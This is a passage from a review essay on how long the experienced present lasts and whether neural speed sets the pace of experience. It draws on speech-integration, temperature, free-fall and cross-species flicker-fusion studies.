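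Pöppel also pointed to ambiguous figures such as the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. He put the time between flips at about three seconds. In the experiments White collected, the average time between flips ranged from 4.4 to 7.5 seconds. When Orbach and colleagues made the drawing blink on and off, the average fell to 1.6 seconds with blanks of 200 ms and rose to 12.5 seconds with blanks of 800 ms. People who see the cube flip quickly also don't tend to switch quickly between two ways of hearing a repeated string of syllables. The flips probably happen because the neurons supporting one interpretation tire and those supporting the other take over.

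The lengths of everyday actions are weaker evidence than they first appear, because researchers have to decide where one action ends and the next begins. Embraces at the Beijing Olympics lasted 3.17 seconds on average, and researchers who filmed people in several cultures found that actions most often lasted two to three seconds. But in one study of chewing, any pause of 1.5 seconds or more ended a burst, and bursts averaged 2.9 seconds. In another, the pause had to last at least two seconds, and the average was 13 seconds.

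The strongest support White found for a three-second limit comes from language. Roll and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they silently read sentences that appeared word by word, with three clauses taking 2.7, 4.0 or 8.1 seconds. The readers seemed to mentally insert a phrase boundary about every 2.7 seconds, however fast the clauses came. White suggests this reflects how quickly words fade from short-term memory when people can't rehearse them. If so, the result concerns memory for words and may not apply to seeing a face or hearing a tune.

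### Scrambled films

The evidence most relevant to ordinary experience comes from Fairhall, Albi and Melcher's *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences* (2014). They reasoned that if the brain integrates events over a window of time, it should cope when events within the window come in the wrong order, but not when the disorder extends beyond it. They divided silent 12.8-second film clips into equal stretches and shuffled short pieces of film within each stretch. Viewers rated how hard each clip was to follow on a scale from 1 to 9.

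In the first experiment, 15 people watched clips scrambled over stretches of 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 or 12.8 seconds. The ratings rose most between 1.6 and 3.2 seconds. The second experiment, with 28 other people and more closely spaced lengths, narrowed the jump to between 2.0 and 2.8 seconds. Scrambling over longer stretches also puts more dissimilar images next to each other and adds more visible cuts. When Fairhall and colleagues adjusted for both, the jump remained in each experiment, and in the first no other increase remained significant.

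White calls this the right kind of research but wants to see it repeated with other senses and materials. The effect was modest, with average ratings in the first experiment covering only about 1.5 points of the nine-point scale. The length of the shots in the clips could also have influenced the result. They lasted 2.78 seconds on average, so scrambling over more than about that length would often have mixed pieces of different shots. The adjustment for cuts accounts for how abrupt this looks, but perhaps not for how hard it is to make sense of two shots shuffled together. Viewers who find a clip hard to follow are also reporting trouble understanding it, which they could have even if events two seconds apart still seemed present together.

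White himself concludes that the brain integrates information over many different lengths of time, none of them special. Parts of a spoken word, whole sentences and the plot of a story each have their own window, which closes when the integration is complete. He therefore thinks that when a window closes depends more on the amount of information than on the number of seconds elapsed, and he cites experiments with speeded speech in support. In his view, what we call the present is the overall result of many such processes.

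### The three-claps objection

Even if every experiment had pointed to three seconds, it would not follow that we experience three seconds at once. Dainton offers a simple test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If you clap three times, a second apart, the first clap is two seconds old when the third sounds. If the present lasts three seconds, you should still directly hear the first clap at that point. Dainton expects that you won't. He thinks Pöppel's figure may reflect something about how the brain handles information but is not plausible as the length of the specious present.

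The objection is convincing if "present" means what a person directly hears or sees, but it relies on introspection and on a sharp line between hearing a sound and vividly remembering it. Phillips suggests that the immediate memory James described is itself a kind of perception, which would blur that line. Pöppel and Wittmann may also mean a period over which events form a single episode. That kind of present could easily be longer than the one Dainton asks about, but its length is also harder to determine. White notes that Montemayor and Wittmann allow anything from about 300 ms to 3 seconds, a range so wide that few results could contradict it.

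### Doing without a specious present

There may be no specious present to measure. Arstila argues that its defenders have never explained how it produces the experience of change. Suppose the notes do and re both appear in a single experience, each with its own position in time. Something still has to make the listener hear re *follow* do. If further perceptual processing does that, the listener should hear the notes first and their succession afterwards, but nobody seems to experience it that way.

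Arstila prefers a theory in which each experience is a snapshot but can still contain change. On this theory, having just heard the note "do" unconsciously affects what it is like to hear "re". Robin Le Poidevin suggests how this could work in vision. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank, the bank seems to move upwards without getting any higher. The brain apparently registers motion separately from changes of position, so an experience of a single moment might include motion. Critics reply that even this motion has to last for a while to be seen, and that the theory would need a similar mechanism for melodies, touch and every other kind of change.

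If Arstila is right, the seven estimates are not estimates of the same thing. Researchers could still ask how long a snapshot lasts and how long one sound can affect the experience of the next, but neither duration would be the length of an experienced present.

### What the models imply for timescales

How much a measurement of the experienced present could reveal about clock time depends on the model. On the retentional model, an experience need not last as long as the period it presents. A state lasting ten milliseconds could present one second or three, just as a short sentence can describe a long war. Even a perfect measurement of how much time people experience at once would therefore not show the minimum time an experience must last. Someone who holds the existence version of the absolute-time view would need other evidence.

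On the extensional model, an experience lasts as long as the events it presents, so a one-second present takes a second. This sets no lower limit on how brief an experience can be, because briefer events would produce briefer experiences. Dainton does argue that streams of consciousness have no strictly momentary parts and that their smallest parts have some finite length, but his argument doesn't specify that length.

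An extensionalist can accept or reject the absolute-time view, depending on which temporal features of an experience must match those it presents. Imagine that a listener's brain runs at double speed and that do, re and mi also come at double speed, so the three notes together take half a second. If the notes must *seem* to last as many seconds as the experience does, they will seem half as long as before, as the felt-duration version of the absolute-time view holds. But Phillips includes simultaneity, order and *relative* duration among the features that match. Each note still takes up a third of the experience, so relative durations match even if the notes seem to last as long as ever.

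The length of the present might also vary within one person. Lockwood suggests that the world seems to slow down in an emergency because the specious present gets shorter in clock time but feels as long as usual. If someone's present shrinks from one second to half a second, a ball moving at four metres a second covers two metres within it instead of four, so it appears to move at half its speed. Phillips suggests instead that thoughts speed up, making the world seem slow by comparison. Both explanations depend on the relation between two processes, and neither requires a fixed number of milliseconds.

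Some theories of consciousness now describe the present in terms of structure. In 2015 Tononi and Koch, working on integrated information theory, described experience as a series of separate snapshots, each lasting about a hundred milliseconds. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) uses the same theory but describes an extended present, made up of moments related as before and after, in which a larger network of directed causal links gives a longer experienced flow. *The New Tractatus Program* (2026), a speculative work, likewise allows a minimum and a maximum length for the present but makes both depend on how the system integrates information. On this approach, a two-second present in humans would not imply a two-second present in a system built differently.

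## Experiments that change the speed of the stimulus or of the brain

Electrical stimulation and rhythmic sounds can shift one brain rhythm while leaving most other neural processes alone. Experimenters can also change speeds more broadly, either by playing a recording faster or slower and checking whether the brain's integration windows change to match, or by warming or cooling neural tissue, which changes how fast the neurons work.

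### Speech at two speeds

People constantly stretch and shorten speech sounds. In a large collection of recordings, the longest versions of a typical phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the "b" in "bat") last about six times as long as the shortest. The auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sound, might collect sound for as long as each phoneme or word lasts, or it might collect sound for a set number of milliseconds and leave the variation to be sorted out later. Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025) tested these possibilities in *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*.

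The researchers recorded brain activity from fifteen people with epilepsy, using electrodes that doctors had placed in their brains to find the source of their seizures. The patients listened to two versions of a story from a radio programme. One was slowed down by a factor of √3 (about 1.73) and the other speeded up by the same factor, both at the original pitch, so every phoneme, word and pause lasted three times as long in the slow version as in the fast one. People can still understand speech at both speeds.

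To measure integration windows, the researchers cut each version into segments of 37, 111, 333, 1,000 or 3,000 ms and played segments of equal length in 27-second sequences. The same segment appeared with different sounds around it. If a patch of cortex has a window of 100 ms, a 37 ms segment never fills it, so the neighbouring sounds always affect the response. A 111 ms segment fills the window for a moment, and at that moment the response should be the same whatever came before or after the segment. The shortest segment that produces such a moment gives the length of the window.

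Neural responses vary even when the sound and its surroundings are identical, so the researchers played each sequence at least twice and used the similarity between the repeated responses as the ceiling for their comparisons. They then correlated the responses to each segment in its different surroundings. The correlation starts near zero, when the window still contains mostly the previous sounds, and rises as the window fills with the shared segment. For each electrode, the researchers calculated the window that best predicted this rise and fall across all segment lengths.

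The median window was 80 ms in and around the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, 130 ms a little further away and 272 ms further still. These windows hardly changed with the speed of the speech. They were a median of 0.06 octaves longer for slow speech (an octave is a doubling), or about 4%. If they had scaled with the length of the words, they would have tripled, a change of 1.58 octaves. The ratio of the observed change to this one is 0.04, where 0 means that a window's length does not change with the length of the words and 1 means that it changes in full proportion.

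The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Speeding Up Speech Doesn’t Speed Up Brain Processing*, gives the lengthening as about 5% "relative to the change in structure durations". This means 5% of the change in the speech, although the windows themselves also happened to lengthen by about 5%. The effect was small but probably real. A statistical model that allowed for differences between patients estimated it at 0.097 octaves, or about 7%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 12%.

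Regions further from the primary auditory cortex, which respond specifically to speech, had longer windows, but these followed the words no more closely than the windows of nearer regions did. Many psychologists and linguists would have expected a closer match in the speech-specific regions. Norman-Haignere (2025) adds that the team got the same result with naturally fast or slow speech, which answers the worry that artificial stretching had disturbed normal listening.

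To check that their method could detect windows that stretch and shrink with the speech, the researchers also tried it on DeepSpeech2, an artificial neural network that turns speech into text through eight successive layers. After the network had trained on 960 hours of ordinary speech, windows in the early layers stayed nearly fixed when the researchers changed the speed, while windows in the later layers stretched and shrank with the speech. In an untrained copy of the network, the later windows did not change in this way. The method can therefore detect such windows, and a system can develop them just by learning to transcribe speech of varying speed. The human auditory cortex apparently does not work this way, even though people also learn to understand speech at varying speeds.

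Each electrode averages the activity of thousands of neurons, though, so changes in individual cells might cancel out. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* rules this out, at least in ferrets. The researchers recorded single cells and found windows from about 15 to 150 ms, with medians of 31 ms in the primary auditory cortex and 54 ms outside it. They then tested 117 cells with speech and ferret calls played at different speeds. Some cells' windows seemed to change with the speed more than others', but when the researchers split the data in half, these differences were not consistent between the halves (a correlation of 0.09). The cells' overall window lengths were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.72.

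People can understand fast talkers even with fixed windows. A 272 ms window contains several phonemes at most speaking rates, and Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that this may be enough to recognise them however long each one lasts. But the auditory cortex has to process more at once when speech is fast. If syllables take 200 ms each, the window contains about one and a third of them, and at twice the speed it contains nearly three.

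The experiment measured windows shorter than a second. Parts of the brain outside the auditory cortex integrate speech over several seconds, and measuring their windows would require many more long segments than a patient could reasonably sit through. Those longer windows might depend on the length of words or sentences, which would fit White's view that integration ends when enough information has arrived. The result therefore has little bearing on a specious present of two or three seconds.

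### When the response stretches but the window doesn't

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. People heard a seven-minute story at its normal speed and in versions that lasted 50%, 75%, 150% and 200% as long. The researchers then stretched or compressed the recorded responses to see whether they lined up with responses to the original.

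In the temporo-parietal junction, a region near the back of the brain's side surface, responses to the versions lasting 75%, 150% and 200% as long as the original matched responses to the original about as well as different listeners' responses to the original matched each other. The match was weaker at double speed, but people also had trouble understanding that version. A separate group of listeners could repeat only 62% of its words, compared with 89% at normal speed. Lerner and colleagues concluded that the brain does not process speech on absolute timescales, and that its integration windows should be measured in units of information.

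This conclusion does not follow for short windows. Suppose a brain region only averages the loudness of the last 100 ms of sound, and a speaker produces a syllable every 250 ms. The region's response will rise and fall every 250 ms, or every 500 ms if the recording plays at half speed. Compressing the slower response by a factor of two will make it closely match the original. The response has stretched because the sound has, but the region still averages over 100 ms.

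Norman-Haignere and colleagues found that responses in their patients' auditory cortex stretched with the speech, while the integration windows stayed almost fixed. The correlations after rescaling were about 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 is the best that the noise in the recordings would allow. Responses in DeepSpeech2 stretched too, even in its early layers and even before training.

Lerner and colleagues expected stretching in early auditory areas, which respond mostly to the current sound. They put more weight on the temporo-parietal junction, which they had earlier found to integrate speech over about 30 seconds. A fixed 30-second window would contain twice as much of the story when the story takes half as long, so the response might be expected to change in more than speed. This is a better argument, but how closely the responses match depends on how much the earlier sentences contribute to them.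 If most of the response reflects the last few sentences, a fixed window and one that follows the story would give similar results. Neither study establishes which kind of window these regions have.

The speed of a stimulus could also alter the speed of the neurons that receive it. Gütig and Sompolinsky (2009) propose such a mechanism in *Time-Warp–Invariant Neuronal Processing*. Signals arriving at a neuron open channels in its membrane. When signals arrive faster, more channels are open at once, the neuron's voltage leaks away sooner, and its effective time constant gets shorter. Faster speech would thus make the neuron work faster without a separate control signal. If this mechanism accounted for most of the integration in the auditory cortex, windows should have changed much more than they did. It may still contribute to the change of about 5%.

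### What stays fixed, and relative to what

The University of Rochester's *Millisecond Windows of Time May Be Key to How We Hear* describes the unit of processing in the speech study as physical time. Nima Mesgarani, one of the study's senior authors, refers in the same article to "a fixed, internal timescale". Mesgarani's wording is more accurate, because the windows stayed the same length in milliseconds when the speech changed speed, but the listeners' brains ran at their usual pace throughout.

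It helps to write the window as a multiple of some time constant in the neurons that produce it:

W = aT

If T is 20 ms and a is 5, the window W is 100 ms. Making every word three times as long changes neither T nor a, so the window stays at 100 ms. If every neural process took a fifth longer, T would rise to 24 ms and the window to 120 ms. A window that depended on clock time rather than neural speed would stay at 100 ms in both cases. The speech study and the ferret experiment changed only the speed of the stimulus. "Yoked to absolute time" therefore means that the window stays fixed in milliseconds when the stimulus changes speed, and it leaves open whether the window would also stay fixed if neural speed changed.

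To find out, someone would have to slow the neurons down, most practically by cooling them, and measure their integration windows again.

### Measuring the effect of temperature

Chemical reactions and the movements of molecules speed up when they get warmer, and neurons depend on both. Physiologists describe the effect with a number called the temperature coefficient, or Q10, which is the factor by which a process speeds up when its temperature rises by 10 °C. If the process has a rate r₁ at temperature T₁ and r₂ at temperature T₂ (temperatures here, not time constants), then:

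Q10 = (r₂/r₁)^(10/(T₂ − T₁))

A process that takes time D will take D × Q10^(c/10) after cooling by c degrees. If an integration window lasts 100 ms and has a Q10 of 2.5, cooling by 2 °C multiplies its length by 2.5^0.2, or 1.20, to give 120 ms. By the same calculation, the median window of 130 ms in the speech study would lengthen to about 156 ms if someone cooled that part of the cortex by 2 °C. If it stayed at 130 ms, something other than the general pace of the neurons would have to explain its length.

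If an integration window kept the same duration when the brain's temperature changed, clock time would not be the only possible explanation. The daily rhythm of sleeping and waking depends on chemical reactions, yet in many animals its period hardly changes with temperature, because the effects of temperature on different reactions cancel out. Evolution might have produced similar compensation in a neural circuit.

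Cooling also doesn't slow everything down by the same factor, because processes in a neuron differ in their Q10. It is often around 1.3 for the drift of ions through an open channel and around 3 for the opening and closing of the channel. The table shows two processes that both take 100 ms at normal temperature.

| Cooling | Process with Q10 of 1.3 | Process with Q10 of 3 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
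| None | 100 ms | 100 ms | 1.00 |
| 2 °C | 105 ms | 125 ms | 1.18 |
| 5 °C | 114 ms | 173 ms | 1.52 |
| 10 °C | 130 ms | 300 ms | 2.31 |

If every process in the brain slowed by the same factor, the ratio would stay at 1 however much the brain slowed down. Cooling slows different processes by different amounts, and a person might notice something odd for that reason alone, even if the relative-time view is right.

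### Slowing down a bird's song

The best-known temperature experiment on timing used male zebra finches, which repeatedly sing a short phrase, or motif. The motif lasts between half a second and a second and consists of syllables of about 100 ms, which contain details as short as 10 ms. A brain region called HVC sends signals to another called RA, which relays them towards the singing muscles. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) tested which region sets the pace. They fitted birds with a 0.7-gram device that could warm or cool one region while the bird sang.

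Cooling HVC slowed the song in all ten birds, by 17% in the least affected and 45% in the most. On average, the motif got 2.8% longer for each degree of cooling, which corresponds to a Q10 of about 1.3. A motif of 800 ms would last about 913 ms after cooling by 5 °C. The song kept its proportions quite well. Details within syllables lengthened by 2.9% per degree, the interval between the starts of successive syllables by 3.1%, and the interval between the starts of successive motifs by 3.2%. The silent gaps between syllables stretched a little more than the syllables did. Apart from being slower, the sounds hardly changed.

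When Long and Fee cooled RA instead, the song's timing stayed the same, apart from a slight slowing, which they traced to HVC also losing heat. To check that the cooling had worked, they recorded RA cells in anaesthetised birds and found that cooling by 10 °C cut the cells' spontaneous firing rate by a factor of 2.5.

Long and Fee explain this by supposing that neurons in HVC fire one after another, like falling dominoes. Each fires a single burst of about 6 ms at its own point in the song. If cooling adds a small delay at every step, the delays add up and the song gets longer. On this account, RA only responds to each burst from HVC as it arrives. If cooling RA slowed its response from, say, 5 ms to 12 ms, every syllable would start 7 ms late, but the intervals between syllables would stay the same.

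The distinction applies to perception too. If each stage of vision passes on its results as soon as it has them, slowing one stage will delay the percept, but it will lengthen an integration window only if that stage determines how long the brain collects information. If an experimenter cooled the brain and a threshold did not change, the result would therefore be hard to interpret unless the experimenter knew which part of the brain that threshold depended on.

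Cooling HVC on only one side of the brain slowed the song less than cooling both sides did. Cooling the left side lengthened some parts of the song and cooling the right side lengthened others, so control of the song's timing apparently alternates between the two sides.

Cooling stretches canary song only up to a point. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* describes an experiment on seven males whose syllables lengthened as HVC cooled by up to 5 °C. With further cooling, many of the complex syllables broke into shorter pieces, so the song's structure changed as well as its speed.

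Brain temperature also varies naturally, and the durations of neural events in birds evidently vary with it. Male finches sing faster to a female than when they are alone. In *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, Aronov and Fee (2012) found that the arrival of a female warms the male's brain, and that this warming largely explains the faster song. Changes in brain temperature over the day also explained daily changes in tempo.

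### Rats judging a second and a half

Singing is a behavior, so the tempo of a bird's song need not reveal how the bird perceives time. The Champalimaud Foundation's *The Timekeeper Within* (2023) describes an experiment on rats by Tiago Monteiro, Joe Paton and colleagues that came closer to measuring perception. They trained the rats to classify the gap between two tones as longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds, then warmed or cooled the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. The rats were more likely to report that an interval was short when the striatum was cooled, and long when it was warmed.

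Patterns of activity in the striatum change in a regular order as time passes, and in earlier work they had changed faster when rats judged an interval to be long. Rats might therefore judge an interval by how far the pattern has progressed. If so, and if cooling slows the pattern by 10%, then after 1.5 seconds it will have reached only the stage it normally reaches after 1.35 seconds, and the rat should report "short". In anaesthetised rats, the researchers confirmed that cooling stretched a pattern of activity in the striatum and warming compressed it, without otherwise changing it.

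The rats did not move correspondingly faster or slower, so it is unlikely that temperature had made them sluggish or hasty. This also shows that the change was local, with the rats hearing the tones and moving at their usual pace while a single internal measure of time ran slow. Similarly, someone whose watch loses six minutes an hour will misjudge how long a lecture has lasted, but the lecture need not feel any shorter. The experiment gives strong evidence that the speed of neural activity causes judgements of duration, but it leaves open whether the second and a half felt different to the rats.

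As in Mioni and colleagues' experiment on the alpha rhythm, the subjects had learned the standard at their normal pace. Rats that both learned the boundary and took the test with a cooled striatum would presumably not have made these errors.

### Warm eyes

Swordfish speed up their vision by warming their eyes. They hunt in deep, cold water, and a modified eye muscle heats their eyes and brain to as much as 10 to 15 °C above the water temperature. *Warm eyes provide superior vision in swordfishes* (2005) reports that warming the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, improves its temporal resolution, which is its ability to follow rapid changes. Depending on how deep the fish dives, this resolution can be more than ten times better than it would be with eyes at water temperature.

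Live Science's *Fish Eyes Adjust Shutter Speed to Track Prey* reports that the fish's critical flicker-fusion frequency was about 2 flashes a second at 6 °C and 40 at 21 °C, compared with about 60 for a person in bright light. The shortest flicker cycle that the fish's eye could follow thus fell from about 500 ms to 25 ms with 15 °C of warming.

These figures imply a Q10 of 20^(10/15), or about 7.4, far above the values of 2 or 3 that are common for single neural processes, so slower reactions alone would not explain the difference. An eye stops following a flicker when its response to each flash becomes too weak to stand out, and cold may weaken the response as well as slow it. The fusion threshold can therefore change much more than neural speed does. Treating flicker fusion as a direct measure of neural speed would imply that a warm swordfish eye runs twenty times as fast as a cold one,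 which is very unlikely.

Heating a swordfish's eye gives its brain a signal with finer detail in time, but how the fish experiences that signal depends on processing after the retina. The measurements concern only the retina, so they don't show that time passes twenty times more slowly for a warm swordfish.

### Fevers and cold dives

Human brain temperature stays within narrow limits, so experiments on people can change neural speed only modestly. A process with a Q10 of 2.5 runs about 1.44 times as fast at a body temperature of 39 °C as at 35 °C. Even so, body temperature seems to affect how people estimate time.

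The American physiologist Hudson Hoagland began one line of this work in the 1930s, when his wife had a fever. He asked her to count to sixty at what she felt was one number a second, and timed her. She counted faster as her temperature rose, and at about 39.4 °C she reached sixty in under 40 seconds. Hoagland thought that a chemical process in the brain acted as a clock and ran faster when the brain was warmer.

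A Q10 of 2.5 would predict a smaller effect. A fever 2.4 °C above normal would speed up such a process by a factor of about 1.25, so a count that normally took 60 seconds should take 48. Mrs Hoagland may have counted quickly even when she was well, and feverish people have other reasons to hurry. But when Wearden and Penton-Voak reviewed the research in 1995, they found that people's sense of time ran faster in nearly all the studies that raised body temperature. There was less evidence on cooling, but in the 1960s Alan Baddeley found that divers counted seconds more slowly after a dive in cold water.

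Warming a person's whole body is closer to uniform scaling than warming a bird's HVC, because it affects every part of the brain. It still slightly changes the ratios between processes, and the outside world keeps its usual speed. The count of sixty compares the speed of the brain with that of the outside world. A person whose thoughts run 1.25 times as fast will reach sixty in 48 seconds on either view of experience. On the relative-time view, those 48 seconds of fever feel as long as a minute normally does. On the felt-duration version of the absolute-time view, they feel like 48 seconds, and the person miscounts because the counting has sped up.

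These studies also include almost no tests of the shorter durations. An order threshold of 40 ms with a Q10 of 2.5 should fall to about 32 ms when fever raises body temperature by 2.4 °C, but practice alone can change order thresholds by more than that. Detecting the difference would require highly practised participants and many trials, and fever or cold makes both harder to arrange.

### Thirty-one metres of free fall

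People who have survived a car crash or a bad fall often say that everything happened in slow motion. If their brains really had sped up, they should have been able to see things that are normally too quick to see. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman tested this in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (2007) by dropping volunteers backwards from a height of 31 metres into a net, a fall that takes about two and a half seconds.

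Afterwards the volunteers used a stopwatch to show how long their own fall had seemed to last, and did the same for other people's falls, which they had watched from the ground. On average, their estimates were 36% longer for their own fall.

During the fall, each volunteer looked at a display strapped to the wrist. It alternated a number with its negative, in which the lit and unlit dots changed places. The number is easy to read at slow rates, but at high rates the two images fuse into an even glow because each dot is lit half the time. The experimenters had found the slowest rate at which each volunteer could no longer read the numbers, and set the display slightly faster than that. If the volunteers' vision had sped up by 36%, an image lasting 40 ms would have been as easy to see as one that normally lasts 54 ms, and they should have been able to read the display as they fell.

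People who were falling couldn't read the display any better than people on the ground, although the fall seemed longer in retrospect. Stetson and colleagues concluded that the slow motion came from memory and not from faster perception. Their result counts strongly against the idea that fear makes the whole visual system run faster, like a camera that takes more frames per second.

The free-fall experiment is weaker evidence about the rest of the brain. Volunteers had only a couple of seconds to read a number while falling backwards, so a slight improvement could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, the display tests whether two images fuse, which depends partly on the eye, and fear does not warm the retina as a swordfish's heater does. Phillips thinks the train of thought runs faster in an emergency. If only later stages like this had sped up, the two images could still have merged before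 reaching them, and the number would have been just as hard to read.

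## Comparisons across species and individuals

Some animals may have brains that naturally run faster or slower than ours, whereas nobody can make a person's whole brain run at twice its normal speed. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested this difference between species in a lecture in St Petersburg in 1860. He thought that animals take in the world in moments, each as long as it takes to become aware of one impression, and that species differ in how many moments they experience per second. William James, who retold the idea thirty years later, put the human rate at about ten moments per second.

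Von Baer imagined a person who experiences 1,000 times as many moments per second as usual but the same total number in a lifetime. An 80-year life would then last about 29 days. Someone born in winter would never see summer, and other creatures would move too slowly for their motion to be visible to that person. At a thousandth of the usual rate, a life would last 80,000 years, and the sun would seem to cross the sky in about 43 seconds.

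These imaginary people come close to uniform scaling, since everything about them changes speed together. A real animal, however, might have quick eyes and an otherwise ordinary brain. Most comparisons of species cover only vision and rely on the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate above which a flickering light looks steady.

### Measuring flicker fusion in animals

A chicken can learn to tell a flickering window from a steady one to get food, so researchers can test whether it sees flicker without needing a verbal report. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment of this kind. The experimenters vary the flicker rate to find the threshold at which the birds can no longer tell the windows apart, and repeat the test at several brightnesses. Brighter light raises the threshold, so researchers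 compare species by the highest value they can obtain.

The other common method is the electroretinogram, a recording of the voltage that the retina produces in response to light. The voltage rises and falls with each flash, and these swings shrink as the flashes speed up. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders* (2026), for example, defines the threshold as the flash rate at which the response has dropped to 5% of a reference level.

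The retina may follow a flicker that later stages of the visual system blur, so behavioural tests often give lower values than recordings from the eye. These recordings therefore set an upper limit on the flicker rate the animal can see. Behaviour is a better guide to perception, though some behavioural tests only check whether the animal's head or eyes reflexively follow a moving pattern, which need not involve experience.

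Method makes little difference in large comparisons. Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues (2022), in *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, collected 200 values for 156 species, about three quarters of them from electrical recordings, and found no significant effect of method. Healy and colleagues found none either. But most species in the larger collection had been studied only once, so few had been tested with both methods.

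The slowest animal in Lafitte and colleagues' collection is a snail. The two insect values in the table below come from *Physiological properties of the visual system in the Green Weaver ant* (2023), and the rest come from a compilation of about 70 species in Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*

| Animal | Highest flicker rate it can follow (flashes per second) | Length of one cycle at that rate |
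|---|---|---|
| Snail (*Lissachatina fulica*) | 0.57 | 1,750 ms |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 67 ms |
| Trout | 27 | 37 ms |
| Human | 60 | 17 ms |
| Salmon | 72 | 14 ms |
| Ground squirrel | 120 | 8 ms |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 7 ms |
| Jack jumper ant | 189 | 5 ms |
| Bees and flies | Up to 300 | 3 ms |

Individual entries are less certain than they look. The compilation gives 65 Hz for the migratory locust, while the weaver ant paper gives 20 Hz for locusts in general. The highest value on record, 300 to 500 Hz for a beetle, comes from its heat-sensing pit organ, and the experimenters who measured it admitted that it was imprecise. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* gives a range of 50 to 90 Hz for humans, and mentions reports of people detecting flicker at 500 Hz when rapid eye movements swept the edges of an image across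 the retina.

### Size, metabolism and light

Healy and colleagues expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have the quickest vision. Fast neural processing uses a lot of energy, and seeing rapid events in more detail is worth the energy only if the animal can react in time. Heavy animals take longer to turn, so they would benefit less. The researchers tested this on 34 vertebrate species, using a statistical model that accounted for similarities between related species.

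The results supported them. A tenfold higher metabolic rate per gram was associated with a threshold about 13 Hz higher, and each additional 10 kg of body mass was associated with a threshold about 2 Hz lower. At that rate, a 1 kg animal would differ from a 10 g animal by only 0.2 Hz, so in this model size matters mainly among very heavy species. Light had a much bigger effect, with thresholds about 41 Hz lower in animals active in the dark, in murky water or at great depth than in those active in bright light.

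Later tests have confirmed the effect of light more clearly than the effect of size. In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues (2016) used the model to predict the pied flycatcher's threshold from its weight and metabolism, and got 95 Hz. The actual threshold is 146 Hz. Lafitte and colleagues found that light and taxonomic class mattered (insects averaged 151 Hz, birds 89 and mammals 42), but body size had no significant effect. Their result only partly challenges the model, because they sorted animals into five broad size groups, left insects and crustaceans out of that analysis and did not test metabolic rate. In *Temporal vision*, Donner (2021) writes that the 2013 study gives "some support" to its hypothesis, and complains that many published thresholds lack adequate records of brightness or temperature.

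The largest comparison so far covers 237 species. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) reports that flying animals have thresholds about twice as high as those of other animals, and that predators chasing fast prey have higher thresholds than animals that eat slow or stationary food. Among aquatic animals, smaller species tend to see faster. University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision* reports that deep-sea isopods, a kind of crustacean, can follow only a couple of flashes a second.

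Thresholds depend strongly on how an animal lives, so it is hard to treat any one of them as a basic unit of experience, unless that unit can differ between species as closely related as trout and salmon.

### Differences between healthy people

Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, tested 88 healthy people aged 18 to 35. Each looked through a blacked-out tube at a small lamp and turned a dial to raise the flash rate until the flashes merged, then lowered it from a higher rate until they reappeared. They then judged whether each of 50 lights, with rates close to their own threshold and shown in random order, was flickering. By this method the thresholds averaged about 50 Hz and ranged from 34 to 61 Hz, so the shortest cycle a person could follow lasted between 16 and 29 ms.

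Forty-nine of the participants came back for two more sessions. About 80% of the variation in the results came from lasting differences between people rather than temporary factors such as tiredness. Some of these differences may still reflect different standards for calling a light steady.

If the threshold measured the pace of experience, the person at 61 Hz would live through nearly 1.8 times as much in a minute as the person at 34 Hz. A difference that large should be obvious in conversation, because the faster person would find other people's speech very slow. Haarlem and colleagues did not look for such a difference, although they suggest studying athletes and video-game players. It seems much more likely that people with different thresholds differ mainly in how they see flicker.

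A link between metabolism and the sense of time in people is also uncertain. *Scientists uncover an intriguing link between your metabolism and your sense of time* (Dolan, 2026) reports an exploratory study comparing healthy adults with people whose cells produce energy poorly because of rare genetic disorders. Resting metabolism was among the factors related to how participants judged time, but the two groups judged it with similar speed and consistency. This doesn't rule out a difference in pace, since someone whose brain had always run slowly would have learned to judge a minute at that speed.

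### From quick eyes to a quick mind

In his Rethink Priorities report, Jason Schukraft makes the most careful case for treating flicker fusion as evidence of how fast an animal's experience runs. The organisation studies how to compare the welfare of different animals, and a minute of pain might contain more suffering for an animal whose experience runs faster, though philosophers dispute this.

Schukraft argues from the function of fast vision. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to work out whether it has been seen, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. If it makes these decisions consciously, fast vision is of little use unless the processes behind the decisions are also fast. Natural selection should then speed up both together, and the squirrel would have more experience per second than a slower animal. A tsetse fly also has very fast vision, but it probably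 reacts by fixed rules, so its vision could speed up its reflexes without changing what it experiences, if it experiences anything.

The argument requires speed to be general across the brain. Schukraft cites research in which people's order thresholds were about the same for every sense, but Kelber and Ulrich's later measurements count against that. He also notes that songbirds have fine timing in both hearing and vision. As far as he knows, nobody has systematically compared the senses across many species.

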